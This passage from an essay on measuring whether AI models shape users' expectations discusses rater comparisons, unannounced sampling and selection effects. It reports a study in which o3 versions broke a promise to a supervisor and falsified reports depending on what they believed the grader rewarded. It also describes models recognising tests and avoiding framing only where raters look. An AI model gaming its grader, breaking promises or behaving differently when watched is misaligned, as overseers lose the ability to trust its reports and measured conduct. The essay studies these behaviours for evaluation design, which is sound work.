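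The list of options can hide a bad choice even more completely. If the evaluator asks only about the type of room, all four sites count as "refundable room in the area". Nobody is surprised, and the gap between exposed users and held-out raters is zero.

Evaluators can look for this by tracking how evenly raters spread their credences across the options. If raters are only guessing about a growing share of the assistant's actions, training may be shifting its behaviour towards actions they can't assess. Evaluators can then brief raters more fully, divide the options more finely, or ask specialists. Specialists cost more, and they also know more than ordinary users, so a large gap between their answers and the user's may show only that the user was uninformed. Asking raters whether the action is acceptable also helps, but only if the briefing mentions the change fee.

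### Models that side with their grader

An assistant can also pass the comparison by framing less whenever it recognises a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studies the incentive behind such behaviour in language models. A model that aims to score well with its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, behaves identically to one that aims to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

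The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers had to set the two authorities against each other because, in earlier tests that gave only one authority's wishes, models often inferred that the others wanted the same thing.

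Each copy then faced a coding task where it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish only by breaking the promise. The team tested an early and a late version from one training run of OpenAI's o3, neither of which had had any safety training.

| Version of the model | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
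|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed wishes changed the early version's behaviour by 16 percentage points and the late version's by 78. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern. The late version also followed the grader more than the early one did on harmless choices of coding style, but its preferences between users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little. A general increase in obedience is therefore an unlikely explanation.

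When the reward depends on held-out raters' answers, those raters become part of the grader. Højmark and colleagues warn that training a reward-seeking model against bad behaviour may only teach it what the grader rewards in particular settings. An assistant could similarly learn to avoid framing wherever raters might look, which would shrink the measured gap without much changing the assistant's behaviour elsewhere.

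The study's results show that training can make a model's honesty depend heavily on what the model predicts its grader will reward. The study didn't test whether this would lead an assistant to change its user's expectations. No model in it was rewarded for low surprise, and nobody measured what users expected before or after a message. The versions of o3 also came from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short programming problems.

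Højmark and colleagues also give examples of models recognising the test. One model chose to follow users' wishes on the reasoning that graders would reward this, and GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user. These examples show that such reasoning occurs, but not how often, because the researchers chose them by hand.

Unannounced sampling makes tests harder for the assistant to recognise. The evaluator picks ordinary conversations at random after they have ended and shows the actions to held-out raters. This reduces users' privacy somewhat, so they need to agree in advance to occasional sampling, and someone has to remove personal details. It also doesn't capture the users' own credences. A form outside the conversation could collect these from a random few users before the assistant acts, as long as the assistant can't see who received it.

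A version of the contrastive method could test expectation-shaping more directly. One copy of an assistant would learn that graders compare its users with held-out raters, and the other would learn that graders look only at users' reports. If the second copy uses more framing, the first copy is holding back because of the check. But finding no difference would be weak evidence of good conduct. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents extensively before the method worked reliably, and they are unsure whether it will work on future models that may notice an implanted belief.

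### Keeping the measure out of training

The strictest defence is to use the comparison for evaluation but never as a reward. The assistant is then not directly trained to satisfy held-out raters, so a small gap between their ratings and users' ratings remains better evidence of good conduct. But the developer gives up the most direct way of reducing expectation-shaping and has to remove its causes instead, for example by giving less weight to the user's surprise in the original reward.

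The measure can still influence the assistant through the developer's choices. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* treats selection and prompts, as well as training, as ways for a system to game a score. Suppose a developer builds 50 versions with equal true gaps, measures each with a typical error of 0.3 bits, and releases the one with the smallest measured gap. On average, luck alone will make that version's gap look about 0.7 bits smaller than it is. If some versions have learned to hide framing in their booking notes, choosing the smallest gap will favour those too.

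A second set of raters and cases corrects for luck in the selection if the developer uses it only after choosing a version. It catches the hidden framing only if the evaluators also change what raters see, for instance by replacing the booking notes with plain descriptions. Each set works only once, because if the developer rejects the version, adjusts it and retests it on the same cases, those cases become part of the selection and the next check needs new ones.
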